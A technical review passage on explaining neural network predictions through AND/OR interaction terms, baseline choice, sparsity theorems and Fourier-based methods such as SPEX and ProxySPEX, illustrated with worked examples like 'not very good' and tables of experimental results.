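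Li and Zhang instead let their procedure adjust each masked output by up to 5% of the prediction whenever this shortens the list of terms. With ten features, the top term combines 1,024 masked outputs, so the adjustments can together change it by up to 51 times the prediction. The procedure cannot distinguish noise from a real pattern that is faint in the outputs but large in the terms. But a pattern that changes no output by more than 5% of the prediction may not matter much to the person reading the explanation, however large its terms are.

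### One changed output, half the terms

A different baseline also changes the masked outputs, this time systematically. Suppose an analyst replaces missing words with blanks instead of deleting them, and the only effect is that "good" alone scores 2 instead of 3. The full phrase still scores −2.

| Words | Term with f(good) = 3 | Term with f(good) = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −1 |
| very | 0 | 0 |
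| good | 3 | 2 |
| not, very | 0 | 0 |
| not, good | −4 | −3 |
| very, good | 1 | 2 |
| not, very, good | −1 | −2 |

Changing one score has changed four of the seven terms. The term for "very" and "good" has doubled, so "very" now looks like a much stronger intensifier, although the score of "very good" is 4 in both cases. In general, changing f(T) by some amount raises or lowers the term of T and of every superset of T by that amount. With 20 features, changing the score of a single word alters 524,288 terms.

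A poorly chosen baseline can also make a simple model look complicated. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, consider the function w(p − 2)(q − 3) at p = 3 and q = 4, where its value is w. If the baseline values are 2 for p and 3 for q, replacing either variable with its baseline makes the function zero, so the explanation is a single term of w for the pair. If both baselines are 1, the explanation has a constant of 2w and terms of −4w for p, −3w for q and 6w for the pair. They prove that for a product of this kind, m wrong baseline values can split one term into as many as 2^m terms.

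The exclusive OR shows the same sensitivity. For three features that are all present, a baseline of zero gives seven terms: three of 1, three of −2 and one of 4. Aghilar and colleagues instead average over random values of the missing features. If any feature is missing, the average output is 1/2, so the other two have no measurable effect and the only term left is 1/2 for all three together. An index that summarises interactions by pairs then either shows nothing or, like the widely used Shapley interaction index, gives each pair a score of size 1/4, even though no pair has an effect by itself.

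Swapping the two ends of the comparison has an even larger effect. If we start from the complete review, with its ten complaints, and measure the effect of removing them, the first nine removals change nothing and the tenth lowers the output by 1. The rule now takes one term instead of 1,023, but an AND of ten features would need 1,023. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) defines OR terms by a similar swap. It takes the AND formula, masks each subset that the formula would keep, and reverses the sign.

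Ren, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the best baseline gives the simplest list, and they train baseline values to achieve this. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, their measure of leftover and newly created effects was 0.12 for the trained values, compared with 0.66 for zeros and 0.80 for averages. This is a reasonable way to avoid clutter, but if an analyst chooses the baseline to make the list short, a short list is no longer independent evidence that the model is simple.

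### Do trained models contain such rules?

Defenders of interaction terms reply that trained models rarely behave like these constructed cases. Ren, Gao and colleagues, who discuss several of the cases themselves, argue that checking whether a number is odd or even is not typical of classification. An OR over many blue patches that identifies the sky would produce many terms, but they suggest treating the sky as one concept and removing it, which would likely leave few terms. In their tests on ten words per sentence, three language models averaged about 30 to 50 salient terms out of 1,024.

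Ren, Gao and colleagues' proof that there are few salient terms assumes, among other things, that the average score rises as more features are kept. Negation can break this assumption. For "not very good", the average score with zero, one, two and three words kept is 0, 0.67, 0.33 and −2, so it rises and then falls. If the sign is reversed, so that the score measures confidence in a negative review, the averages are 0, −0.67, −0.33 and 2, which still fall at first. In the three language models, 10–15% of the samples violated the assumption, and these averaged 43 to 80 salient terms, compared with 29 to 51 for the rest. The researchers attribute the violations to incomplete training. Negation could be another cause, although its effect may average out in longer sentences.

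OR-type overlap occurs inside trained networks. Aghilar and colleagues switched ten of GPT-2's attention heads, which move information between words, on and off in all 1,024 combinations while the model completed sentences with a name. One pair of heads was purely redundant, with a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy. Pairs of a different type worked almost only in combination, with an average synergy of 0.383 and a redundancy of 0.003. These results are only indirect evidence about words or image regions, because attention heads are not input features.

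Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) measured cancellation directly in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. They add up the terms of each order, sum the absolute values of these totals, and divide the result by the sum of the absolute values of all individual terms. A value of 1 means that terms of the same order do not cancel. In the worked example, the totals are 2, −3 and −1 and the absolute values of the individual terms add up to 10, so the value is 0.6. They allow OR terms as well as AND terms, and found an average of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks. On average, more than half of the combined size of the terms therefore disappears when terms of the same order are added.

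Even this measure misses cancellation between orders. If we write the ten-feature OR as AND terms, all terms of the same order have the same sign, so the measure gives a perfect score of 1, although the 1,023 terms cancel to a total of 1. Zhang and colleagues accept that AND and OR terms are "not the only possible representation" of what a network has learned.

A short list of salient terms can still consist of fragments of a NOT or an OR, so counting the terms will not settle the disagreement. Comparing each salient term with the sum of that term and its supersets would be more informative, and the model's outputs on all 1,024 masked versions of an input are enough to do this. If the two usually agree in sign and approximate size, reading terms individually is fairly safe. Researchers could also train models on data with known rules, including long ORs and double negations, and count how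 many terms each rule needs. For ordinary models, the fairest test is to compare how well a list of terms and an equally long list of formulas reproduce the masked outputs under several baselines.

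## How many AND and OR terms does a trained network need?

An OR over ten complaints takes 1,023 AND terms but only one OR term, so the length of an explanation depends on which kinds of term it may use. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University (Li and Zhang; Ren, Gao and colleagues) allows both kinds, and argues that a few dozen terms are then enough to reproduce a trained network's output on every masked version of an input.

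### The AND-OR model

The explanation's score for a masked input is the sum of the values of the terms that apply to it. An AND term applies when all its features are present, and an OR term applies when at least one of them is. The two kinds of term are the same when there is only one feature.

OR terms alone can also reproduce every masked output exactly. If N is the set of all features, Li and Zhang's formula for the OR term of a subset S is:

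ω(S) = − sum over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · f(N without T)

This is the AND formula for μ(S) with a minus sign in front and with kept and masked features swapped, so f(N without T) replaces f(T). The swap works because an OR switch is off only when all its features are missing, so "off" is an AND of missing features. Suppose a review contains two complaints and either is enough for a score of 1. The score is 0 with both complaints masked, 1 with only one masked and 1 with neither masked. Applying the AND formula with the swap gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, and the minus sign in front makes the OR term 1.

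The table shows three ways to write the scores of "not very good". The last column mixes the two kinds of term.

| Words | AND terms only | OR terms only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −6 | −4 |
| very | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| not, very | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| not, good | −4 | 5 | OR 3, AND −1 |
| very, good | 1 | 0 | AND 1 |
| not, very, good | −1 | −1 | AND −1 |
| Sum of absolute values | 10 | 14 | 10 |

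For "good" alone, the OR column gives −1 + 5 + 0 − 1 = 3, because every term that contains "good" applies. The OR terms have the same sizes as the joint effects in the full phrase, but the opposite sign for pairs, because both measure the effect of removing words from the complete input.

### Splitting the score

Ten features have 1,023 AND terms and 1,023 OR terms, but only 1,023 masked outputs to match, so infinitely many mixtures of AND and OR terms fit the outputs exactly. Li and Zhang represent each mixture by splitting every output f into an AND part, f/2 + p, and an OR part, f/2 − p, with a separate number p for every subset. Once p is fixed for every subset, the two formulas determine all the terms.

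They choose p by minimising the sum of the absolute values of all the terms, the same penalty used in LASSO regression. A new term is worthwhile only if it reduces the total size of the others by more than its own size, so many terms end up at exactly zero. In their 2026 experiments, Zhang and colleagues also let the explanation differ from each output by up to 2% of the average difference between the scores of the complete and fully masked inputs.

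Even with an exact fit, this objective does not always determine the answer. In the table, the AND list and the mixture both have five nonzero terms and a total size of 10. No other mixture has a smaller total. To check this, compute

−μ(not) + μ(good) − μ(not, good) + μ(very, good) − μ(not, very, good)

for any set of masked outputs. For a single AND or OR switch of size 1, the result always lies between −1 and 1. For "not very good" it is 10, so the sizes of the switches must add up to at least 10.

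The two lists suggest different strategies, and someone who saw only one would have no reason to suspect the other. In the AND list, "good" is worth 3 and the pair "not" and "good" is worth −4. In the mixture, "not" is worth −4 by itself, the pair has an AND term of only −1, and an OR term adds 3 if at least one of the words is present.

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) show in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* that this also happens with trained networks. They fitted the split twice for the same BERT sentiment model and the same input, starting the optimisation from different values of p, and kept the 100 largest terms of each kind. The two sets overlapped by only 21%. With ten features, two random selections of 100 subsets would overlap by about 10%. A salient term from a single run is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on that combination.

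### Conditions for a short list

A network could in principle need every term. Ren and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of salient AND terms that depends on how the score behaves under masking and not on the network's architecture. Let a(m) be the average score over all masked inputs that keep exactly m of the n features. They make three assumptions:

- No term has an order above some limit M, which is smaller than n.
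- The average a(m) never falls as m increases.
- For any smaller number m′, a(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p · a(m), for some constant p. If p is 1, removing half the features costs at most half of the average score. If p is 2, it costs at most three quarters.

The proof links these averages to the terms by counting how often each term contributes. A term of order k contributes to a masked output only if all k of its features are present. This is true for a fraction C(m, k)/C(n, k) of the inputs that keep m features, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of m. The average a(m) is therefore the sum, over all orders k, of this fraction times A(k), the total of all terms of order k. In the worked example, the totals for orders 1, 2 and 3 are 2, −3 and −1. For inputs with two words, the fractions are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which gives 4/3 − 1 = 1/3 and matches the average of −1, −2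 and 4.

The assumptions about the averages keep a(m) between 0 and m^p · a(1). At most M totals account for these averages, so the totals are also limited in size. Ren and colleagues show that each total is of the order of n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction to the exponent.

A small total could still hide many large terms that cancel. Let η be the part of their combined absolute size that survives cancellation, so that the combined size is |A(k)|/η. Each salient term has at least the threshold size τ, so the number of salient terms of order k is at most

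|A(k)| / (τ · η)

The limit is useful when η is well above zero and becomes meaningless when the terms cancel almost completely.

Ren and colleagues tested the theorem on 1,000 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Three language models predicted the next word, and the features were ten words chosen from each passage. The researchers left out passages where the predicted word was a filler such as "the" or where the ten words barely affected the model's confidence.

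| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages where a(m) never falls | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Average salient terms in those passages | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Average upper limit from the theorem | 198 | 293 | 184 |

The measured p was about 0.9 to 1.5. The theoretical limit is 18–29% of all terms, and the measured counts are around a sixth of that limit. For ten features, counting the terms is therefore more informative than using the theorem. The counts also vary widely between passages. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation is 52, nearly twice the mean.

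The theorem could matter more for long inputs. With p = 1.5, going from 10 to 100 features multiplies n^p by about 32 and the number of subsets by about 10^27. This comparison assumes that p, δ and η stay about the same. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate the averages by sampling masked inputs, so they can check p and the rising average on longer inputs. They can't obtain η this way, because it depends on the individual terms.

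### Counts in newer models

The 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues drops the limit on the order but still requires the average score to rise. It replaces the condition on p with a smoothness condition, under which the gain from one additional feature may change by at most C/n from one step to the next, for some constant C. In "not very good" the average gains are 0.67, −0.33 and −2.33. They change by 1 and then by 2, which is a lot for scores of this size.

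Their limit on the number of salient AND and OR terms is again a total divided by η and a threshold. The total is the smallest combined size the order totals can have while reproducing the averages to within the tolerance. Since it depends only on the n + 1 averages, the researchers could compute it without a network. For each of several settings, they drew 10,000 random sequences of averages that met both conditions and reported the value that 95% of the sequences stayed below. Most possible sequences therefore allow only a short list of salient terms, but sequences from trained networks may not resemble those drawn at random. Zhang and colleagues also checked real networks and report that most inputs meet both conditions.

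The average number of salient terms ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across four image classifiers, language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and PointNet, which classifies three-dimensional shapes. About 2,000 terms were possible, or about 1,000 for PointNet. The inputs were 1,000 photographs, 100 sentences and 100 motorbike shapes, each divided into nine or ten features. Larger models did not need noticeably more or fewer terms than smaller ones.

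Across all masked inputs, the sum of the 100 largest terms reproduced nearly all of the variation in the network's output, with an R² of 0.997. This is strong evidence that 100 terms are enough for these inputs, but weaker evidence that all of them are necessary, because ten first-order terms would also give a high R² for a network whose output is nearly a sum of individual feature effects.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective encourages short lists, but it cannot alone explain counts this low. If all 1,023 outputs must be matched exactly, minimising it is only guaranteed to reduce the number of nonzero terms from 2,046 to 1,023, and a network with random outputs would generally need all 1,023. The further reduction to fewer than 80 must come from the networks, the 2% tolerance and the threshold. Ren and colleagues also found few salient terms using only AND terms, with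 no split to optimise, although they too adjusted the outputs slightly to remove noise.

The threshold matters because a term just below it is not necessarily zero. Ren and colleagues argue that most terms below the threshold are zero, since adding and subtracting so many outputs would rarely leave a tiny remainder by coincidence. But tiny terms can arise systematically. If each of ten features multiplies a starting score of 1 by 1.1, the terms are 0.1 for single features, 0.01 for pairs, 0.001 for triples, and so on. With a threshold of 5% of the largest term, only the single features and pairs are salient. The other 968 terms are individually negligible but together make up 9% of the rise above the starting score. A count of salient terms is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of fit such as R².

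A hundred terms are also a lot for an input of ten words. If the terms contain three words each on average, each word appears in about 30 of them, and its effect depends on which other words are present. The list works well as a compact record of 1,024 outputs, but a person would still have to summarise it to describe the model's strategy.

### The choice of ten features

Computing every term limits these experiments to about ten features, which the researchers choose. Zhang and colleagues used the ten most active of 25 regions in photographs and picked meaningful words and phrases by hand in sentences. The experiments remove and restore only the chosen features, leaving the rest of the input unchanged.

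This choice can make a list shorter. Suppose an analyst keeps "not" fixed in "not very good" and masks only the other two words. The score is −1 with neither word, −1 with "very", −2 with "good" and −2 with both. Relative to the new starting point of −1, the only nonzero term is −1 for "good". The list shrinks from five terms to one, but it no longer shows the negation.

Ren and colleagues chose their ten words from those not on the list of common words, or stop words, in NLTK, a text-processing package. The list includes "not" and "very", so only "good" in this phrase could have been a feature. Their counts may therefore understate how many terms a model needs for negation. Merging words has a similar effect. If "not good" is a single feature, the −4 for the pair becomes part of a first-order term.

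Ren and colleagues reply that their theorem applies to any choice of features. As a check, they enlarged the regions in images of handwritten digits from 3 × 3 pixels to 5 × 5 and 7 × 7, and most terms stayed close to zero. This shows that the result does not depend on the size of the regions, but it doesn't show that the result would hold if every part of the input were a feature.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* comes closer to such a test. It uses every word of a multiple-choice question and its answer options as a feature, including "NOT" in "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs". The largest 3% or 5% of the terms reproduced the masked outputs with little error. This question and its options have 13 words, which give 16,384 AND and OR terms, so 3% is about 490 terms.

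If explaining a model always took a fixed percentage of the possible terms, the number of terms needed would still double with each added feature. Ren and colleagues' theorem predicts much slower growth. Researchers could test which pattern holds by explaining the same sentences with 8, 10, 12 and 14 features and recording how many terms they need to reach the same R².

### Terms that inputs and models share

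Chen and colleagues suggest choosing between equally short lists by preferring terms that also appear in other models trained for the same task. They explain several models at once, and for each subset of features, the main penalty counts only the largest term across the models. A term that one model already uses therefore adds little to the penalty when another model uses it too. A smaller penalty on all the terms prevents the optimiser from filling the lists with redundant ones. In their tests on pairs of sentiment models, language models and digit classifiers, the method increased the overlap between the lists and made them slightly longer.

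Shared terms are a sensible choice for learning what a task requires, but less suitable for auditing a single model, where an unusual term may be the most important thing to find. The method also favours agreement by design, which makes later measurements of agreement harder to interpret.

Two of the group's 2026 papers follow Chen and colleagues' procedure. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, compared pairs of open language models, from BERT-Large to Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They counted a term as shared if both models had it with the same sign. On average, 2 to 22 of a model's terms were shared with its partner and 58 to 78 were not. The shared terms were larger, involved fewer words and mostly raised the score of the predicted word.

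Among the more advanced models, shared terms accounted for 61–77% of the score. This measure compares the net total of the shared terms with the net total of the others. If the shared terms add up to 3 and a model's own terms are 5 and −4, the measure gives 3/(3 + 1) = 75%, although most of the combined size belongs to the model's own terms. Lou and colleagues consider the cancelling terms to be noise, but negation also produces terms that cancel, such as the 3 for "good" and the −4 for "not" and "good". They also explained only words that both models rated as likely, which may have increased the agreement, and they did not test the largest or closed models.

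To compare different inputs to the same network, Zhang and colleagues divided each of 50 photographs of people with glasses into nine parts, such as the forehead, nose and mouth, and listed the 100 terms that were salient most often. On average, these covered 83.0% of the salient terms in a photograph. For motorbikes with nine parts, the figure was 68.7%. A person could therefore study one list of 100 terms and use it for many inputs of the same class. This works because every face has the same parts. A reusable list is harder to build for text because sentences have no such fixed parts.

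Terms with few features are also more likely to carry over to new data. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of a dataset and measured what share of the first network's terms also appeared in the second. The share was above 70% for single features but about 33% for terms with six features. Positive terms carried over more often (42.7%) than negative ones (31.6%).

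The order of the terms also changes during training. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning Over-Fitted Features* (2024) reports two phases that coincide with changes in the gap between training and test error. In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025), Cheng, Zhang and colleagues found that the network first loses the random terms left over from its initial settings and keeps mostly low-order ones. Once the gap starts to widen, it adds mainly medium-order terms. They observed this in several image classifiers and a small BERT model.

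These findings are a reason to trust low-order terms more than high-order ones, which are also more affected by noise, but they don't justify leaving high-order terms out of an explanation of a particular prediction. If a network has memorised a combination of six features, that combination is part of how it reaches its answer, even if it would be useless on new data.

### When the list is not short

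The exclusive OR of ten features, which is 1 when an odd number of them are present and 0 otherwise, needs a term of −512 if only AND terms are used, and adding OR terms still leaves at least one large term. This follows from summing the model's outputs on all 1,024 masked versions of a ten-feature input, with a plus sign when the number of features present is even and a minus sign when it is odd. Any AND or OR term that leaves out a feature contributes nothing to this sum, because each input with that feature cancels the same input without it. Only the AND term and the OR term for all ten features remain, and each contributes plus or minus its value. For the exclusive OR, the sum is −512, so the sizes of these two terms must add up to at least 512, however the output is split between AND and OR terms.

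Ren and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether ten binary digits contained an odd number of ones. It classified all 1,000 training sequences correctly, and its p was between 9.9 and 19.7, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 for the language models. At p = 9.9, n^p is about 8 billion, so the theorem sets no useful limit on the 1,023 terms.

Periodic functions are another exception they list. Suppose each feature adds 90 degrees to an angle and the model outputs the sine of the total. With zero, one, two, three and four features present, the output is 0, 1, 0, −1 and 0, and the pattern repeats. The AND term for a pair is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, and for a triple it is −1 − 0 + 3 = 2. With ten features, the term for the full set is −32, and 768 of the 1,023 AND terms are nonzero, although a single sentence describes the rule.

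Random noise in the outputs also fills the list, as described earlier. Ren and colleagues consider the other exceptions untypical of classification. This is plausible for photographs, because a partly hidden object usually still looks somewhat like itself. But language models also have to count, do arithmetic and follow instructions with several negations, so the number of terms they need probably depends on the task as well as the model.

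### Small changes to a prompt

Language models sometimes change their answer when only the formatting of a question changes. The study of prompt sensitivity applies the AND-OR model to this problem. It covers 50 open models and five prompt templates that differ in details such as capital letters and separators. For each pair of templates, the researchers compared the salient terms for the words of the question.

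When the answer changed, about half of the salient terms switched sign, and only 2.7–6.8% kept both their sign and approximate size. Most terms were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. In one example, the term for "lay" and "eggs" changed only from 0.62 to 0.61, while the term for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06.

To rank the models, the researchers divide the change in each term by the average of its two absolute values and then average the results. The score is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every term switches sign. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the most stable model, with a score of 1.27, and Mistral-7B-v0.3 was the least, with 1.75. Within the same series, larger models had lower scores. Scores were also lower for models with instruction tuning and for prompts that included a worked example. Models that send each word to a few specialised subnetworks had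 higher scores than ordinary ones. The reductions in score came mainly from low-order terms, which were already the most stable.

The study interprets unstable terms as a hidden weakness of the models, which an analyst would miss by checking only the answers. The scores tend to be lower for models that give the same answer across templates, and the ranking hardly depends on the threshold for salient terms. However, the extraction method could cause some of the instability. In the two equally short lists for "not very good", the AND term for "not" and "good" is −4 in one and −1 in the other. The study would classify this as a large change, although every masked output is the same.

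Researchers could separate the two explanations by extracting the terms several times from the same model with the same template, starting the optimiser from different values each time, and measuring how much the terms vary. Variation between templates would be evidence about the model only if it exceeded this amount. Researchers could also compare the masked outputs directly, since these do not depend on how the method splits the score.

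## How can the large terms be found without computing them all?

Exact methods work only up to about twenty features, but a long film review has a thousand words. If only a few terms are large, a small sample of masked outputs may be enough to find them, but an analyst doesn't know in advance which of the 2^1000 subsets to check.

SPEX and its faster successor ProxySPEX, both from the University of California, Berkeley, make this search practical. They write the masked outputs as a sum of parity functions instead of AND functions, which can change how many terms are needed.

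### Parity functions instead of AND functions

The parity function of a subset T equals 1 if an even number of its features are missing from the input, and −1 if an odd number are missing. Any set of masked outputs is a sum of these functions, each multiplied by a number called its Fourier coefficient:

F(T) = average over all subsets S of (−1)^(number of features of T missing from S) · f(S)

In "not very good", the four masked outputs that include "good" add up to 3 and the four without it add up to −2, so the coefficient for "good" is (3 + 2)/8 = 0.625. (Kang, Butler and colleagues count the features that are present instead of those that are missing. This reverses the sign of the odd-order coefficients and changes nothing else.)

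| Words | Interaction term | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 0.125 |
| not | −1 | −1.625 |
| very | 0 | 0.125 |
| good | 3 | 0.625 |
| not, very | 0 | −0.125 |
| not, good | −4 | −1.125 |
| very, good | 1 | 0.125 |
| not, very, good | −1 | −0.125 |

No word is missing from the full phrase, so every parity function equals 1 and the coefficients add up to −2. The coefficient of a pair is half the difference between the average score when both words are present or both are missing and the average score when only one is present. For "not" and "good", these averages are −1 and 1.25, so the coefficient is −1.125.

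The phrase has five nonzero interaction terms but eight nonzero Fourier coefficients. An AND switch over m features is a product of m factors of the form (1 + sign)/2, where the sign is 1 for a present feature and −1 for a missing one. Multiplying out the brackets gives 2^m coefficients of 1/2^m each. Wang, Rachev and Fabozzi (2026) use this expansion in *The Logic of Factor Portfolios* for stock-picking rules such as "high momentum AND low volatility". They show that the OR of two conditions has the same first-order coefficients as the AND, but a pair coefficient of the opposite sign.

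An AND of ten words has one interaction term and 1,024 Fourier coefficients. The exclusive OR of ten features has 1,023 interaction terms but only two Fourier coefficients: 1/2 for the empty set and −1/2 for all ten features. *Nearly Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Fourier-Sparse Boolean Functions* (2026) notes that a rule with outputs coded as 1 and −1 has a single nonzero Fourier coefficient only when it is a parity function or the negative of one. An OR of ten complaints has many terms in both forms. Anyone who reports that a model has "few interactions" therefore has to specify which form they used to count them.

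### Noise, and the way back to AND terms

The product of two different parity functions averages to zero over all masked inputs. This property, called orthogonality, lets an analyst estimate each coefficient separately as an average, which reduces random errors. If each of the eight outputs has a random error of 0.1, a Fourier coefficient has an error of 0.1/√8 = 0.035, compared with 0.28 for the three-word interaction term.

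Orthogonality also makes it easy to decide which coefficients to keep. By Parseval's identity, the average squared output equals the sum of the squared coefficients, so leaving out a coefficient of size c adds exactly c² to the average squared error. If we keep only the constant and the coefficients for "not", "good" and the pair, the four omitted coefficients add 4 × 0.125² = 0.0625 to the error. The variance is 4.36, so R² is 0.986.

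A Fourier model can be converted back into AND terms:

μ(S) = 2^|S| · sum over all T ⊇ S of (−1)^(|T|−|S|) · F(T)

For "not" and "good", this gives 4 × (−1.125 + 0.125) = −4, as before. If we convert the shortened model instead, the terms are −1 for "not", 3.5 for "good" and −4.5 for the pair. No term includes "very" any more, so the term of 1 for "very good" is lost. The omitted coefficients were only 0.125 in size, but the conversion multiplies them by 2^|S|, so a high R² for the Fourier model does not guarantee that the AND terms are right.

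The conversion also magnifies noise, but the coefficients usually have much less noise to begin with. Suppose an analyst estimates the coefficients from 20,000 random masks and each output has an error of σ. Each coefficient then has an error of about σ/141. If only one coefficient kept in the model involves all five features in a given set, the AND term for that set has an error of 32σ/141, or about 0.23σ, compared with 5.7σ for the direct calculation.

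Shapley values depend only on coefficients of odd order. A feature's Shapley value is twice the sum of F(T)/|T| over the odd-sized subsets T that contain it. For "good", this is 2 × (0.625 − 0.125/3) = 1.17. The coefficient of −1.125 for "not" and "good" has even order, so changing it would leave all three Shapley values the same.

### Fitting every term up to a fixed order

Earlier methods avoid a search by including every subset up to a chosen order. Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf fit a sum of AND terms to the masked outputs by least squares. Faith-Banzhaf weights all masks equally, while Faith-Shap gives more weight to those that keep very few or nearly all of the features.

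Refitting the terms that are kept works better than simply dropping the rest. For "not very good", Faith-Banzhaf with a cap of two changes the other terms to compensate for the missing three-word term. "Good" goes from 3 to 3.25, and the pair "not" and "good" goes from −4 to −4.5. Each of the eight outputs is then off by only 0.125, the size of the one Fourier coefficient above the cap.

SHAP-IQ, a general framework for Shapley-type interactions, estimates these interactions from sampled masks and uses each model run for many terms. But it still has to list the subsets, as do Faith-Shap, Faith-Banzhaf and the Shapley-Taylor index, and 128 features have 341,376 triples. In the SPEX experiments, fourth-order methods were practical only for inputs of up to 15 features, and second-order methods for up to 63.

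### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX chooses its masks so that Fourier coefficients add together in a known pattern. The masks work like the settings of a few switches, with each feature wired to a random selection of the switches. Flipping a switch toggles every feature wired to it between present and missing. Eight switches have 2^8 = 256 settings, which give 256 masks however long the input is. A Fourier transform of the model's outputs on these masks gives 256 sums, each combining all the coefficients whose parity functions respond to the switches in the same way.

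For "not very good", suppose one switch controls "not" and another controls both "very" and "good". The four settings keep the full phrase, only "very good", only "not", or nothing, and their scores are −2, 4, −1 and 0. The transform gives the sums in the middle column.

| Subsets whose coefficients add together | Sum | Sum after toggling "good" |
|---|---|---|
| (none) and {very, good} | 0.25 | 0 |
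| {not} and {not, very, good} | −1.75 | −1.5 |
| {very} and {good} | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| {not, very} and {not, good} | −1.25 | 1 |

Each of the last three sums contains one large coefficient and one small one, so the sum is a fair estimate of the large coefficient. To find out which subset it belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs with a shift, which toggles certain features in every mask. The right column shows the result of toggling "good". A coefficient changes sign if its subset contains "good" and stays the same otherwise. The third and fourth sums change sign, so their large coefficients belong to {good} and {not, good}. The second keeps its sign, so its large coefficient belongs to {not}. (This small example uses all eight masks and saves nothing. The saving comes with longer inputs.)

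Toggling one feature at a time would take 1,000 shifts for 1,000 features, but toggling groups takes far fewer. For example, we can number seven features in binary and use one shift for each of the three digits, toggling the features that have a 1 in that position. If the large coefficient belongs to a single feature, the shifts that change the coefficient's sign show which digits of the feature's number are 1. Feature 5 is 101 in binary, so its coefficient changes sign in the first and third shifts.

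This scheme can fail for larger subsets because different subsets can produce the same pattern. For example, features 1 and 2 together (001 and 010) produce the same pattern as feature 3 (011). SPEX avoids this with a BCH code, a type of code used to correct errors in digital messages. The code provides a longer list of shifts, about t · log₂(n), for which all subsets of up to t features produce different patterns. Decoding succeeds if the number of features in the subset plus the number of misread signs is at most t. With t = 5, SPEX can identify a three-word subset even if two signs are misread.

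Decoding usually fails when a sum contains several large coefficients, so SPEX uses three independent wirings. Suppose coefficients of 3 and 2 share a sum of 5 in the first wiring, but the 3 is the only large coefficient in its sum in the second. SPEX identifies the 3 in the second wiring, subtracts it from the 5 in the first, and can then identify the 2. This procedure, called message passing, continues until it finds no more coefficients.

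The number of model runs is about C · 2^b · t · log₂(n), where C is the number of wirings, b the number of switches and n the number of features. With C = 3, b = 8, t = 5 and n = 1,000, this is about 38,000. The actual design uses 43,008 because the codes come in fixed lengths and each wiring also needs a round without a shift. At one run per second, that takes about twelve hours. For inputs of up to 14 features, computing every masked output takes fewer runs than SPEX.

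SPEX relies on there being few large coefficients, and Kang, Butler and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail otherwise. It fails, for example, on an AND of ten words. The AND's 1,024 equal coefficients fall into at most 256 sums, and every sum that contains one of them contains at least four, so SPEX cannot isolate any of them in any wiring.

### How closely the fitted models match

Kang, Butler and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. A DistilBERT model rated film reviews, with words as features. A small Llama model answered questions from DROP, which requires counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The features were words for DROP and sentences for HotpotQA. For both question-answering tasks, the output measured how likely the model still was to generate its original answer when some features were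 masked.

The table gives R² on 10,000 random masks per input. LIME, a widely used first-order method, fits one number per feature.

| Input | SPEX | LIME | Best fixed-order method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 (order 4) |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 (order 2) |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 (order 2) |
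| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | too slow |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.72 (order 3) |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |

Fixed-order methods are about as accurate as SPEX, and sometimes more accurate, on inputs short enough for them to run. The advantage of SPEX is that it can also handle longer inputs. For the longest reviews, its fitted model had only 82 coefficients on average, fewer than the number of words, and still explained more of the variation than LIME did. But it left 29% of the variation unexplained for those reviews, and 45% for the longest DROP passages.

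SHAP did much worse, with an R² of −17.31 on the longest reviews. A negative R² means the fit is worse than always predicting the average. Shapley values are designed to add up to the complete prediction, not to reproduce masked outputs, so this result is only weak evidence against using SHAP for its usual purpose.

The random masks also limit what a good R² shows. Nearly all random masks of a 1,000-word review keep between 450 and 550 words, so the test measures how the model handles text with about half its words missing. A five-word pattern survives intact in one mask in 32, and a ten-word pattern in one in 1,024. A model could therefore rely heavily on such a pattern in the original review with little effect on the score.

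### ProxySPEX: large subsets come with smaller ones

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by using a pattern in the coefficients that SPEX found. When a set of several features has a large coefficient, removing one feature usually leaves a subset that also has a large coefficient.

They measure this with the direct subset rate. For each of the k largest coefficients, they compute the share of one-feature removals that lead to another subset on the list, then average these shares. If the list is the constant, {not}, {good} and {not, good}, the rate is 100%. If {not, very} replaces {not, good}, removing "very" leads to {not}, which is on the list, but removing "not" leads to {very}, which isn't. The rate is then (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 87.5%. In 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, the rate was above 80% for every list length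 they tried.

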